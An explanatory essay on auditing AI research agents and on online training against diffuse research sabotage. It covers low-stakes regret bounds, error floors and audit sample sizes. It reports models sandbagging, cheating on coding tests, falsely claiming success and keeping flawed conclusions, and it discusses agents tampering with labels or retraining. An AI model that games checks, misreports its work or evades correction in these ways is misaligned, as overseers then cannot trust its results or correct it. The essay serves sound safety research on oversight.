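# Auditing and Online Training Against Small, Accumulating Failures in AI-Conducted Research

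## Research by AI systems and harm that accumulates

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that let it read papers, write and run code, and take a research project from a question to a written result. The companies that build these models also use them for research, including research on whether the next model will be safe to release. The agents produce work faster than people can check it. Most single mistakes do little harm. A badly designed experiment wastes some computing time, and a later experiment often exposes it. But if a tenth of several thousand results are slightly skewed toward the wrong conclusion, a research group can drop a good method or trust a model it shouldn't, and nobody will be able to identify the result that misled them.

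Two remedies for this problem are audits and online training. An audit is a careful check of a single research output that ends in a label such as "sound" or "degraded". Auditors have time to check only a sample of outputs. Online training continues to train a deployed model on the work it is doing, guided by the auditors' labels. Whether the combination works depends heavily on which faults the auditors can see and why the model produced them.

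### What a research agent produces

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes "AI scientists" as systems that chain ideas, code, experiments, analysis and a manuscript into one loop. The output of any stage can be degraded, meaning materially worse than a competent, honest effort would have produced, whatever the cause. Judging whether output is degraded requires a standard of comparison. In the tests described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which checked whether models sabotage safety research, the UK's AI Security Institute gave its graders notes on what optimal and sub-optimal work looks like in each scenario, but an auditor of new research usually has no such notes.

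The fault can lie in the idea. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of model and supporting software on 100 tasks from published science and used an automated judge to sort the failures in the 800 runs into 45 patterns. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In 52.5% of runs, the agent claimed that an experiment tested a hypothesis when it did not. In 44.6%, it set a condition for disproof that could not be met. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of the field, reports that sound ideas also often lose quality when they are turned into working code.

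In the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the program often ran but did something other than what the report described. The judge found a mismatch between code and stated method in 72.1% of runs. Crashes and similar engineering faults, which are easier to notice, made up only 7.9% of all the failures they counted.

Experiments can go wrong by being too small or too easy. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover known results, has categories for agents that leave out critical control conditions and for agents that run only a handful of samples. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) classed 82.1% of the papers from one agent, Kimi Code, as underpowered, meaning they rested on too few experiments. All the agents in that comparison tended to test their new methods against older baselines, even when their own related-work sections mentioned more recent ones.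 A method that beats a five-year-old baseline may be no advance, even if every number in the comparison is correct.

Analysis leaves even more room for such failures. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) looked for faults such as data leakage, where test examples slip into training, and selective reporting of whichever model scored best. But an analysis can mislead without any such fault. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and questions but varied one paragraph of instructions, which stated a belief, such as that immigration weakens public support for the welfare state or that it strengthens it. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents given opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects, even after the researchers had scrambled the data to remove any real link.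 An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. The bias came from which models the agents tried and which one they chose, but the reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, much as a journal reader would, and not the 99 alternatives.

Errors also occur in the write-up. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numbers in 18 agent-written papers back to the agents' own files. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five were real values that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. These errors can be harder to catch than invented numbers because the values do appear in the files, and 87–95% of them passed a quick search for the number there.

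### Diffuse and concentrated threats

A diffuse threat is harm that takes many small bad actions, none of them serious alone. Suppose an agent runs several hundred comparisons between two methods for detecting dishonest answers, and in many of them it tunes the better method a little less carefully than the worse one. Any one comparison would pass as ordinary sloppiness, but together they lead the company to adopt the worse method. A concentrated threat is harm that one or a few actions can cause. For example, an agent that runs the last safety test before a release could report that the model passed when it failed.

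In *How can we solve diffuse threats like research sabotage with AI control?*, a blog post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Vivek Hebbar describes the distinction as a spectrum and adds that each bad action in a diffuse threat is only weak evidence of ill intent. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in a risk assessment, which lists "diffuse sandbagging" and "targeted undermining" of safety-relevant research as separate pathways to harm.

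A threat's place on the spectrum can change. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes effective sabotage of research as something that would take some number Z of bad actions, such as faking data or adding bugs to code. A more capable system may find actions that each do more damage, which would lower Z. The sketch lists online training as one way this could happen, even though online training is also part of the remedy.

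Small errors can accumulate even when no agent means harm, because later work builds on earlier work and agents readily build on their own errors. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents claimed in 119 runs with what the logs recorded. On a task where agents try to train a small language model faster, only 16% of the experiments that the agents read as improvements actually beat the run's best result so far. On a chip-design task the share was 29%. On the training task, running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most deliberate changes did, so the agents mistook noise for progress. Of 324 follow-up experiments on that task, 194 (60%) built on an improvement that was not real. The training-task figures come from at most eight runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but they show how misreading one experiment can undermine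 several later ones.

### Three causes of a degraded output

Sometimes the model is not good enough to do the research well. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) debugged code, managed hardware and ran large experiments without human help. But they lacked the judgement to know when to act on substantive feedback, and they struggled to find new hypotheses when the data contradicted their first ones. The resulting papers were weak, and there is no reason to think the agents could have written better ones.

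A model may also be able to do the work properly but have learned in training to produce work that only looks right. If the people or programs that score its work cannot tell a correct result from one that is merely convincing, training rewards both equally, and the convincing one often takes less work to produce. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the errors that survive this process will mainly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. It cites developers' own tests on coding tasks with no honest solution, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those rates do not carry over to ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed, but they show that a model can make it look as if it has succeeded at a task it cannot do.

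The third possibility is that the model deliberately does worse than it could, which is usually called sandbagging. There is little evidence of this outside experiments that induce it. Current models do not appear to sabotage research of their own accord, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance, according to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026).

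In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research (the effort to make AI systems behave as intended), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly distinguishes between incapable models, capable models whose work people fail to evaluate well, and models that sabotage or hold back. The distinction matters because it affects what training has to do. A model underperforms when it does worse than its abilities allow. This includes sandbagging and habitually producing work that only looks right. In both cases the model can do better work, and training might bring it out. If the model lacks the ability, training has to create it, and a few labels a month are unlikely to be enough.

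### Why one bug rarely reveals its cause

Suppose an auditor opens an agent's script and finds that 40 of the 500 test examples also appear in the training data, which makes the new method's score too high. Exactly the same script could have been produced for three different reasons. The agent may never have thought to check for overlap. Earlier training may have rewarded high scores, which this kind of overlap produces. Or the agent may have noticed the overlap and left it in to spoil the result.

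An agent's written admission of a flaw doesn't establish why it left the flaw uncorrected. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work during self-review and then reported the conclusion unchanged, which would look like misconduct in a human scientist. Their explanation is that the self-review is just more text, and nothing in the system requires the report to change in response. A model that had learned to please a careless grader, or one that was sandbagging, could leave the same record.

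A pattern over many outputs can distinguish inability from avoidance, while a single wrong answer could come from either. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that neuropsychologists use to spot patients feigning memory loss. On a test with two choices per question, a person who knows nothing will get about half the answers right. Someone who gets only 30 out of 100 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because guessing would produce a score that low only about once in 25,000 attempts. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) also bases its statistical test on a series of scores.

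Neither approach transfers easily to research. Looking for below-chance scores doesn't work for an experimental design, which has no chance level. The method has trouble even on tests that do have one. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, small models told to underperform drifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. This matters less for the audit, because the auditor has to judge the quality of the output and can leave its motive open. But the cause of a poor output matters when the company tries to train on the auditor's verdict.

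### The loop of auditing and retraining

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the very large set of internal numbers its behaviour depends on. Fine-tuning is further training after a model's main training, typically on a smaller set of examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A label is the auditor's verdict on one output. Engineers can turn labels into rewards, say 1 for sound and 0 for degraded, or have the auditor correct the faulty output and fine-tune the model on the corrected version.

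Agents produce a batch of work, and the company draws a random sample from it. Auditors check and label each sampled output, engineers retrain the model on the labels, and the cycle repeats with the retrained model's next batch. An audit by itself repairs only the outputs in the sample, but retraining can also improve work that nobody checks, because the same weights produce all of it. This may be enough for diffuse threats, because in a low-stakes setting the company can retrain the system before small harms add up. However, retraining also spreads the auditors' mistakes, since the model receives full reward for a faulty experiment that an auditor marks as sound.

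A running example, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple, makes these effects easier to calculate. A company's agents produce 1,000 research outputs a month, of which 100 are degraded, and auditors check 20 outputs at random. Half of the degraded outputs contain obvious errors, such as a table that contradicts the text, and the rest contain errors that are hard to see, such as a poorly tuned rival method.

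| Type of output | Number per month | Chance that an audit marks it as degraded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 900 | 10% |
| Degraded, error easy to see | 50 | 80% |
| Degraded, error hard to see | 50 | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of degraded outputs that an audit recognises as degraded. If the auditors checked everything, they would catch 45 of the 100 degraded outputs, 40 with easy errors and 5 with hard ones, so overall sensitivity is 45%. The false-flag rate, the share of sound outputs that an audit wrongly marks as degraded, is 10%. An average monthly sample of 20 contains 18 sound outputs, one output with an easy error and one output with a hard error.

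The 45% figure combines two very different groups. Half of the bad outputs have hard-to-see errors, and an audit marks these as degraded 10% of the time, the same rate as for sound outputs. The label therefore can't distinguish these outputs from sound ones, and training on it doesn't favor a sound experiment over one with a well-hidden flaw.

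## Why low stakes per decision allow correction by retraining

Retraining a model is a sensible safeguard only if the mistakes it makes before it improves do little harm in total, because retraining does nothing about an experiment that has already misled someone. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, gave a precise condition for this, which he called the low-stakes setting, in which only average behaviour matters.

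### The definition

A model receives a series of inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and answers each x[t] with an output y[t]. For a research agent, x[t] might be a request to compare two methods and y[t] the report it returns. T, the horizon, is the number of decisions in the deployment.

Christiano scores each output y by U[t](y), the total value people can expect if the model outputs y at step t and an aligned model, one that behaves as intended, makes every decision after that. The largest possible difference in U[t] between two outputs is ρ (rho), the most value that any one decision can lose. The latency k is the number of decisions a model makes before training on earlier ones takes effect, so the output at step t+k can benefit from training on everything up to step t.

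Regret is the total value lost compared with a reference model that behaves as intended. Christiano aims to keep it within O(ρk√T), or at most some fixed constant times ρk√T. Because this limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions, T, the average loss it allows falls as decisions accumulate. If ρ, k and the constant are all 1, the limit is 100 units over 10,000 decisions and 1,000 units over a million, so the average falls from 1% of the maximum loss per decision to 0.1%.

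The product ρk is roughly the damage a model can do before the first correction reaches it, and the setting counts as low-stakes only if that damage is small compared with the total value at stake. Suppose the company in the running example, which produces 1,000 outputs a month, retrains weekly, so k is about 250. If the worst possible output wastes one day of a researcher's time, the company risks about 250 days, which a large laboratory can absorb. If one output can settle whether a dangerous model is released, ρ is enormous and weekly retraining offers no protection. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano gave the extreme case of a system that starts killing people once in a quadrillion decisions, which is unsafe despite its excellent average performance.

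The definition of U[t] also means that a threat can be diffuse and still fall outside the low-stakes setting, which matters when many results feed one large decision. Suppose a harm needs 100 steps, each harmless without the others. The first 99 cause no loss by this measure, because an aligned model taking over at that point would never take the last step. The hundredth step then causes the entire loss, so ρ is as large as the harm itself. If each step did a hundredth of the damage instead, ρ would be small.

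### Splitting the total into single decisions

The argument first divides the total loss from an agent's decisions into a loss for each decision. Suppose an agent makes three decisions, and aligned decisions throughout would be worth 100. With the agent's actual first output and aligned decisions afterwards, the value is 98. With its actual first two outputs and an aligned third decision, the value is 97, and with all three actual outputs it is still 97. The losses from the three decisions are therefore 2, 1 and 0, which add up to the total loss of 3.

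The same thing works for any number of decisions. Write y*[t] for the output an aligned model would give at step t. Having the agent act at step t and an aligned model act from then on is the same situation as having an aligned model act at step t+1, so U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y*[t+1]). When the differences are added up, everything cancels except the first and last values:

regret = sum over all t of ( U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) )

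Each term concerns one decision and is at most ρ. A model that never learned could still lose ρT in total, but training is now simpler because it can improve each output separately, without accounting for how that output will combine with the agent's later mistakes.

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert, had already used this device. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) describes an algorithm, AggreVaTe, that scores an action by how badly the task goes if the expert takes over afterwards. The expert can supply that score, or the researchers can let the task run on and measure it. An auditor of research can rarely do either, so she would have to estimate how much worse off the research programme will be if a report stands and all the work built on it is competent.

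### How gradient descent keeps the sum small

Christiano uses the theory of online learning to bound the sum. In online gradient descent, the learner acts, finds the slope of its loss at its current weights, and moves the weights a small step downhill before acting again. The theory covers convex losses, which are losses where a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys where the learner could get stuck.

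The proof is short. Let D be the greatest distance between two permitted settings of the weights, G the steepest slope of the loss, and η (eta) the size of the step. Now follow the squared distance between the current weights and the best fixed weights. Whenever the current weights do worse than the best ones by some amount, convexity guarantees that the downhill step reduces this squared distance by at least 2η times that amount, minus at most η²G² for overshooting. The squared distance starts no higher than D² and cannot go below zero. Over T decisions, the total shortfall is therefore at most

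D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

Small steps make the first term large because the learner improves too slowly, and large steps make the second term large because it overreacts to each loss. Setting η to D/(G√T) balances the two terms and gives a regret of at most GD√T. The product GD is the most that a loss with slope at most G can vary between two settings, so it corresponds to ρ. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) gives this bound and also shows that an opponent who picks the losses can force a regret of about a third of it. No algorithm can therefore improve on √T growth in general, though more sharply curved losses allow much lower regret.

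The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a bound of 1.5 GD√T that holds even though the next loss may be completely different from every earlier one. The step sizes can be set without knowing T in advance.

This is why changing inputs do little harm in a low-stakes setting. Most guarantees in machine learning hold only for inputs like the ones the model trained on, and research constantly breaks that condition. Agents may switch from speeding up training runs to designing tests for dishonesty, and their first attempts may be poor. But each poor attempt does at most ρ harm, and the company can start training on the new work as soon as the agents produce it, so nobody has to foresee the new tasks and prepare the model for them.

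However, the standard bound measures regret against the best single setting of the weights. If no setting does well on both the spring's and the summer's work, a model can have low regret and still perform poorly. Christiano's reference model also changes as the real model becomes more capable, whereas the textbook comparison is fixed. He replies that similar methods can compare the model with an improved version of itself. He would also accept a comparison with one aligned model, the most competent available at the end of training, although he expects that to be harder to prove.

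### Feedback that is accurate and arrives in time

Christiano first assumes that developers can compute U[t](y) exactly. He accepts that they can't, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He therefore requires only that the model do as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can judge now, rather than in every outcome.

That deals with bad luck, such as when an auditor rightly approves a careful experiment whose result later fails to replicate. It doesn't deal with auditors who consistently approve a certain kind of bad experiment. Christiano leaves this problem open on purpose, because the low-stakes setting is meant to isolate the search for a good objective, meaning a way of scoring outputs that captures what people want. He told Filan that good scores and low stakes together should be enough for online training to work. In a research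 company, the audits have to supply those scores.

Late feedback is less of a problem than Christiano's bound implies. The bound grows in proportion to k. In the example with weekly retraining, k is 250 and a year's work is 12,000 outputs, so k√T is about 27,400. This guarantees nothing, because a model that got every output as wrong as possible would lose only 12,000. The bound would drop below the maximum possible loss only after 62,500 outputs, which is more than five years of work.

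For convex losses there is a better bound, which Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, trace to an argument from 2002. The argument uses 250 learners that take turns, each making every 250th decision, so the feedback on a learner's last decision always arrives before its next one. With k learners and T decisions, each learner has a regret of about √(T/k), and the total is k√(T/k) = √(kT). For the year's 12,000 outputs this is about 1,730 instead of 27,400. This rate is the best possible, up to constants, when the delay is fixed.

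Delays vary, since one audit may take an afternoon and another may need a full replication. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, prove a regret of roughly √(T + total delay) for an algorithm that does not need to know beforehand how curved the losses are. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that a learner can skip a few very slow cases, so these need not ruin the result. Suppose 50 early outputs out of 10,000 have faults that come to light only at the end. Their delays add up to about 500,000, whose square root is 707, but skipping them adds at most 50 to the regret. This works only if slow cases are exceptions, because a learner has little to learn from when most results take years to judge.

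A more serious gap is that the theorem assumes the learner receives the slope of its loss after every decision, while an auditor gives only a verdict on a finished output, and most outputs are never audited. When the learner sees only a score, the bound that Ryabchenko and colleagues prove for general convex losses grows with T^(3/4), where T is the number of decisions, and with the square root of the number of adjustable weights. That bound would drop below the trivial limit only once the number of decisions exceeded the square of the number of weights, which will never happen for a model with billions of weights. Any hope of learning from a few audit labels therefore has to come from evidence about how language models learn.

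### Neural networks are not convex

A neural network's loss has many local minima, and nobody has a general proof that gradient descent finds a good one. Christiano concedes this but thinks the argument still holds. He argues that failing to find the best weights hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the sensible comparison is with the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why finding the aligned model is not much harder than finding the unaligned one.

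The reply lowers the standard. A company deciding whether to hand research to agents also cares how they compare with its human researchers, who may be better than the best model that training can find. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) separates the two comparisons in its analysis of AggreVaTe. The learner falls short of the expert by at most T(ε_class + ε_regret), where T is the length of the task. More rounds of training shrink ε_regret but not ε_class, which is the gap between the expert and the best policy the learner can represent. ε_class can also be negative, if the learner is able to do better than the expert.

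Some theory extends to deep networks. *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (2021) proves a regret bound for online gradient descent on networks whose weights stay very close to their starting values. The permitted distance shrinks as the network gets wider, so the result covers only small adjustments to a network.

Christiano said in 2021 that the experiments he knew of fitted the theory, and that he would change his mind if experiments showed online training going wrong. Later experiments give some reason for doubt. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. The researchers call this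 decline in the ability to learn new things "loss of plasticity".

Neural networks can also lose their ability to learn during reinforcement learning. A simulated ant learned to walk using PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. Its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps, even though its environment had not changed. This is a problem for the low-stakes argument, which depends on the model adapting as readily late in deployment as at the start. If adapting gets harder each time the inputs change, regret can grow faster than √T.

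Language models show a milder version. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of each, and after every cycle tested how efficiently a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually learned it less efficiently. The decline began later in larger models, after the first cycle for the two smallest and after the seventh for the 83-million-parameter model, but the delay grew less than in proportion to model size.

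I don't think this refutes Christiano, because neither experiment tested training on audit results. One cycle in the language experiment used 40 billion tokens, far more text than a few dozen audited reports a month would contain. The models were also tiny compared with current research agents. In the image and ant experiments, keeping the weights small or continually resetting a few little-used parts of the network largely preserved the ability to learn. A company that trains continuously on everything its agents do should worry more than one that occasionally fine-tunes on audited work.

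### Training that the model cannot corrupt

This argument assumes that the AI cannot prevent its own correction. An agent that could alter the audit labels, stop the retraining or quickly seize resources from its developers could make its early mistakes permanent. Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting excludes such cases by requiring that AI systems cannot do these things faster than developers can collect new data and retrain them.

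Christiano defends this as a fair assumption because it concerns the environment and not the algorithm. He told Filan that researchers who assume a model has adopted the right goal can end up pushing most of the difficulty into that assumption. It is harder to do this by assuming that nothing in the environment can go badly wrong very fast. He admits that the environment and the algorithm aren't fully separate, since U[t] depends partly on how developers train the model. A training system that the agents can edit may turn a low-stakes job into a high-stakes one. A company therefore has to make the assumption true by keeping the labels and the training code out of its agents' reach, which it can't do by auditing reports.

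### The errors that training never removes

Suppose all these conditions hold except accurate scoring. In the running example, 50 of the 1,000 monthly outputs had flaws that did not show up in the audit labels. If training removes every other kind of error, 5% of outputs will still be flawed. This 5% is the error floor, the error rate that remains after training because the training signal misses those errors.

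*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests in a footnote how to add the floor to Christiano's bound:

O(ρk√T + ρε'T)

Here ε' is the error rate that remains after successful training. The first term is the loss incurred while the model learns, and the second is the loss from errors it never learns to avoid. The footnote gives the formula as a possible form of the claim, without proof.

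Results on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's payoff, suggest that this form is right. *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (2020) considers feedback that contains random noise and is also biased by up to ε. Its algorithm has a regret of order d√T + dTε over T rounds, where d is the number of dimensions. The noise averages out, but the bias adds to the regret in every round. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) cites a proof that a term of order εT is unavoidable in a similar setting. So an auditor who wrongly flags one sound report in ten at random mostly slows learning, while one who always overlooks a badly tuned baseline adds to the loss for as long as the deployment lasts.

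With constants ignored, ρ = k = 1 and ε' = 5%, the two terms are:

| Decisions (T) | Cost of learning (√T) | Cost of the floor (0.05 × T) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

The floor and learning terms are equal at 400 decisions, but at a million the floor term is fifty times larger. These figures are pessimistic because they count every missed error as the worst possible one, but the errors would have to be fifty times milder to make the two terms equal again.

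Latency affects how long it takes for the floor, which is the loss from failures the auditors don't recognise, to exceed the worst-case loss from learning. With a latency k of 250 and the better bound of √(kT), the two are equal at 100,000 outputs, which is more than eight years of work at 1,000 a month. Until then, the worst-case loss from learning is larger, and a company can reduce it by retraining more often. At any fixed latency the floor eventually becomes larger, and faster retraining doesn't lower it, so in a long deployment the failures auditors miss matter more than how quickly the model learns from the ones they recognise.

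Christiano warns that low stakes do not make a situation safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous harm there, one small step at a time, if people could not understand what the systems were doing. The safeguards would keep ρ small and the retraining could run on schedule, but the harmful steps would continue because the people scoring them would see nothing to correct.

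## How many outputs to audit, and how to choose them

Online training depends on audits for its scores, and each audit can take an expert hours or days. In the running example, the company audits 20 of its 1,000 monthly outputs. That is enough to find an example of bad work in most months, but not nearly enough to detect that a model has become somewhat worse. The auditors' mistakes make such a decline about ten times harder to detect.

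### The chance of meeting a degraded output

Let p be the share of outputs that are degraded. An output drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one degraded output is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A company that wants this chance to reach some level C can solve for the number of audits:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

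With p = 5% and C = 90%, this is −2.303 divided by −0.0513, or 44.9, so the company needs 45 audits. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give the same figure for audits that test whether staff understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. The formula reproduces all nine of their numbers:

| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
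| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

For small p, a 90% chance of finding at least one degraded output takes roughly 2.3/p audits, and a 99% chance takes roughly 4.6/p, so halving the failure rate doubles the number of audits needed. The size of the pool hardly matters. Drawing 20 different outputs from a pool of 1,000 with 100 degraded ones gives a chance of 88.1%, while the formula, which assumes an endless pool, gives 87.8%.

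Vets use the same reasoning to support claims that a country's cattle are free of an infection. A sample can't prove that no animal is infected, so vets pick a low infection rate, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely they would be to find no infected animals if the infection were that common (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). A research company could likewise set 5% as the highest rate of degraded outputs it will accept and plan for 45 or 90 audits.

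Auditors have to draw outputs at random from all the work. Suppose ten teams of agents each produce 100 outputs a month, and all of one team's outputs are degraded but none of the others' are. A sample of 20 from the whole pool has an 88% chance of including a degraded output. If the auditor saves effort by taking all 20 from one randomly chosen team, that chance falls to 10%.

### Auditors who miss errors

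The 88% also holds only if the auditor recognises every degraded output she sees. In the running example, auditors recognise only 45% of them, so a random audit has a 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5% chance of a true catch. The chance of at least one true catch in 20 audits is 1 − 0.955^20, or 60%. Reaching 90% would take 51 audits instead of 22.

Most of those catches are of easy-to-see errors. In a month, the company has a 56% chance of catching at least one output with an easy-to-see error, but under a 10% chance of catching one with a hard-to-see error. For a 90% chance of at least one true catch of a hard-to-see error, it would need 460 audits, which would take 23 months.

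A month without a flag is also weak evidence that the work is sound. If a perfect auditor finds nothing in the month's 20 audits, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of outputs are degraded. But if every output had an error that auditors flag only 10% of the time, they would still flag nothing in about 12% of months (0.9^20).

### False flags, and when to suspect a model

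If all the work in the example were sound, auditors would still flag 10% of it. With the actual mixture, they flag 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 45% = 13.5%, an average of 2.7 flags a month instead of 2. Auditors would raise at least one flag in 88% of months even if every output were sound, so a flag by itself is no reason for alarm. Only a third of flagged outputs are degraded, because degraded work accounts for 4.5 of the 13.5 percentage points.

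To tell the two flag rates apart, a statistician first chooses how often the test may go wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of raising an alarm when all the work is sound and an 80% chance of raising one when the flag rate is really 13.5%. On a normal curve these correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations. The number of audits is then

n = ( (1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.135 × 0.865)) / (0.135 − 0.10) )²

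The numerator is 0.493 + 0.288 = 0.781. Dividing by 0.035 and squaring gives about 500 audits, which takes 25 months at 20 a month. The company would expect 50 flags if all the work were sound and 67 or 68 from the mixture, and would raise the alarm at about 62. By then the agents would have produced 25,000 outputs, about 2,500 of them degraded.

Testing each month separately doesn't solve this problem. An alarm triggered by five or more flags would go off in 4% of months if all the work were sound and in 12% with the mixture.

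A company probably doesn't think all its agents' work is sound, so a more realistic worry is that a new model is worse than the last one. The next table gives the number of audits needed to tell a model with 15% degraded outputs from one with 10%, using the same error limits and assuming the extra errors have the same mix of easy and hard.

| Auditors | Audits needed | Months at 20 a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
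| Perfect | 250 | 13 |
| 45% sensitivity, no false flags | 600 | 30 |
| 45% sensitivity, 10% false flags | 2,440 | 122 |

If the extra degraded outputs all have hard-to-see errors, the flag rate stays at 13.5% and no number of audits will reveal the difference. A company that retrains weekly would deploy more than a hundred versions of the model over 25 months, so 500 pooled audits would measure an average across all of them. Even a clear rise in flags would not show what caused it. Auditors therefore need either a very large change in the flag rate or evidence from outside the routine sample to suspect a particular model.

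Checking flagged outputs a second time helps more than adding a few audits. Meletis and colleagues note that veterinarians usually treat the false-positive rate as zero because they investigate every positive test until they confirm it or rule it out. In the running example, this would require fewer than three extra investigations a month. If those investigations were reliable, they would cut the 122 months in the table to 30, but they would not catch degraded outputs that auditors passed the first time.

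A company that wants an estimate of the degraded rate can correct for known auditor errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a 1978 formula to language models that grade answers. In the terms used here, it is

degraded rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

For the example, this gives (13.5 − 10) / (45 − 10) = 10%, the true value. But dividing by 0.35 makes the random error about three times larger. After a year of 240 audits, the 95% margin would be about 12 percentage points, so the company could say only that between 0% and 22% of the work was degraded. A perfect auditor would narrow the range to between 6% and 14%.

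Even those margins assume that the company knows its auditors' error rates, which it has to measure on outputs whose quality it already knows. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that correctly labels 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and that passes 30% of the answers it grades. Estimating the share of correct answers to within a range 10 percentage points wide takes about 200 answers with known labels, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of others.

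A wrong assumption about the false-flag rate can produce a wrong verdict. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates how many positive tests are compatible with an infection rate below 1%. There must be fewer than 15 positives among 500 people tested for tapeworm, and fewer than 8 among 500 pigs, whose test gives fewer false positives. In the running example, if the company believed the false-flag rate was 10% when it was actually 13.5%, it would conclude that 10% of entirely sound work was degraded.

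### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of being audited. In a stratified sample, the company sorts outputs into groups, such as research teams or types of experiment, and then draws a set number at random from each. In risk-based selection, auditors choose the outputs where they expect problems.

Suppose a score marks 200 of the 1,000 outputs as risky, perhaps because an agent worked unsupervised for a long time or reported a surprisingly large gain. Sixty of these are degraded, as are 40 of the other 800. The table below compares the choices for 20 audits and a perfect auditor. The last column gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimated degraded rate and the true 10%.

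| Selection | Risky and other outputs audited | Degraded outputs found, on average | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random | 4 and 16, on average | 2.0 | 6.7 points |
| Stratified, in proportion | 4 and 16 | 2.0 | 6.3 points |
| Mostly risky | 15 and 5 | 4.8 | 8.1 points |
| Only risky | 20 and 0 | 6.0 | No estimate possible |

Concentrating on risky outputs more than doubles the number of faults that auditors find, which helps a company that needs training examples. But it also makes the raw fault rate too high: 4.8 degraded outputs out of 20 is 24%, in a sample that contains mostly risky outputs. To correct this, the company can weight each audited output by the number it represents, which is about 13 for each of the 15 risky outputs and 160 for each of the five others. The weighted estimate is right on average, but a single fault among those five raises it by 16 percentage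 points.

Weighting works only if every output has a known chance of selection above zero. If auditors look only at risky outputs, they can't tell whether the other 800 contain 40 degraded ones or 400. Some audits therefore have to be random, either across all the work or within every group.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs both kinds of audit. It audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it selects others by risk to collect what is owed. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one system could do both jobs, using IRS records from 2006 to 2014 and a budget of 600 audits a year.

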